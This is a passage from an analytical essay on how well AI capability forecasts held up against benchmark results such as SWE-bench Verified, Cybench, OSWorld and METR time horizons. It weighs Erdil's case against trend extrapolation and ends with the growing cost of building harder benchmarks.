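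Elicitation can matter as much as a year of progress. The two scaffolds for Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed by 29 points on SWE-bench Verified, and the low-elicitation forecast reached 90% almost two years later than the high-elicitation one. On Cybench, the two forecasts were only 11 points apart, probably because few people had yet tried hard to raise the scores. The high forecast may have been so far below the result because it extrapolated from those weak attempts. Many survey respondents made a different mistake about Cybench, expecting companies to avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test because of the scrutiny they might attract.

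The results are noisy too. The 1.13 on RE-Bench covers only five of the seven tasks, and Epoch notes that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if anyone had tested them. The survey's organisers raised the final score on OSWorld, a test of computer use, from 66.3% to 72.6% after Epoch published its analysis. OSWorld's builders had also changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the final score and the original forecast don't refer to quite the same test.

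Time horizons have a similar problem. Cotra made her January forecast before METR corrected the fitting mistake described in its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). The correction had a small effect compared with the uncertainty in the human times, which ErnestScribbler found could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. An error that large could make either of her forecasts look nearly perfect.

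### Extrapolating from present abilities

The misses so far concern tasks on which models already had some success. In the Epoch AI essay *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) argues that the greater risk of error is in tasks that AI can't yet do at all. Those tasks have no trend to extend, so forecasters tend to assume that future AI will be a better version of today's. Erdil thinks this leads them to underestimate progress badly, because he expects most of AI's future economic value to come from such tasks.

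Past assessments of AI have missed abilities that it later gained. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Frey and Osborne assumed that computers could do only what a programmer could spell out in rules, shortly before machine learning made that unnecessary. A 2016 table of AI's abilities by the computer scientist Andrew Ng didn't include answering questions, writing programs or doing mathematics. Erdil thinks the economist Daron Acemoglu made the same mistake in 2024, when he estimated that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% in ten years. Acemoglu multiplied the share of work that language models could affect (20%) by the share of that work worth automating (23%) and by the saving on it. Erdil accepts the result for "LLMs, but better", but expects AI in ten years to do much more than that.

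As an alternative, Erdil reasons from the human brain, which shows that a machine with certain resources can do these tasks. Erdil estimates that developers already have enough computing power and, for most tasks, enough data, and lack only a good enough learning algorithm. Erdil assumes that people have so far used 10^30 operations searching for one, and that evolution used at most 10^45 to find the brain's algorithm. If every power of ten in between is equally likely to be the amount needed, and total use grows a thousandfold by 2030, the chance of success by then is 3/15, or 20%. Erdil halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the reasoning, and considers the result a low estimate.

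The result of this calculation depends largely on the assumption of equal likelihood, which no data support. The forecast can't be checked before 2030, and Acemoglu's estimate can't be checked before the mid-2030s. The old mistakes that Erdil lists were mostly judgements about what kind of work suits computers, so they aren't evidence against numerical trends. Erdil concedes that extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level.

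These results are the best argument for keeping trends as the baseline. Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, which criticizes time horizons, quotes the AI Futures Project calling METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Even the best available measure may be poor, but someone who rejects it needs another method with a better record. In the forecasts scored here, extending a trend was more accurate than assuming no change, while departing from the trend sometimes improved accuracy and sometimes reduced it. Greenblatt's expectation of an 8-hour time horizon by August 2025 was well reasoned but more than three times too high.

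The two positions apply to different tasks. The Remote Labor Index didn't exist when Erdil wrote, and its first published result was 2.5%. A forecaster with only that number had no trend to extrapolate, and nine months later the best score was 16.1%. When a benchmark has a single result near zero, a forecaster has to reason about why models fail and what would fix it, or give a very wide range. Once several generations of models have scored well above zero, the trend in their scores is a better starting point, with extra uncertainty near the maximum score and after a change in training method.

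Predicting what future models can do still requires extrapolation, because a developer can't run SWE-bench Verified on a model it hasn't trained. Benchmarks make the forecast more relevant, because the forecaster can extrapolate the ability in question instead of loss. Once the model is trained, its benchmark score shows whether the forecast was right.

The later results needed to check forecasts are becoming expensive to obtain. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates the cost of adding 50 tasks of 32 hours each to METR's suite. Having two people attempt each task would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost over a million dollars, excluding the cost of writing the tasks.
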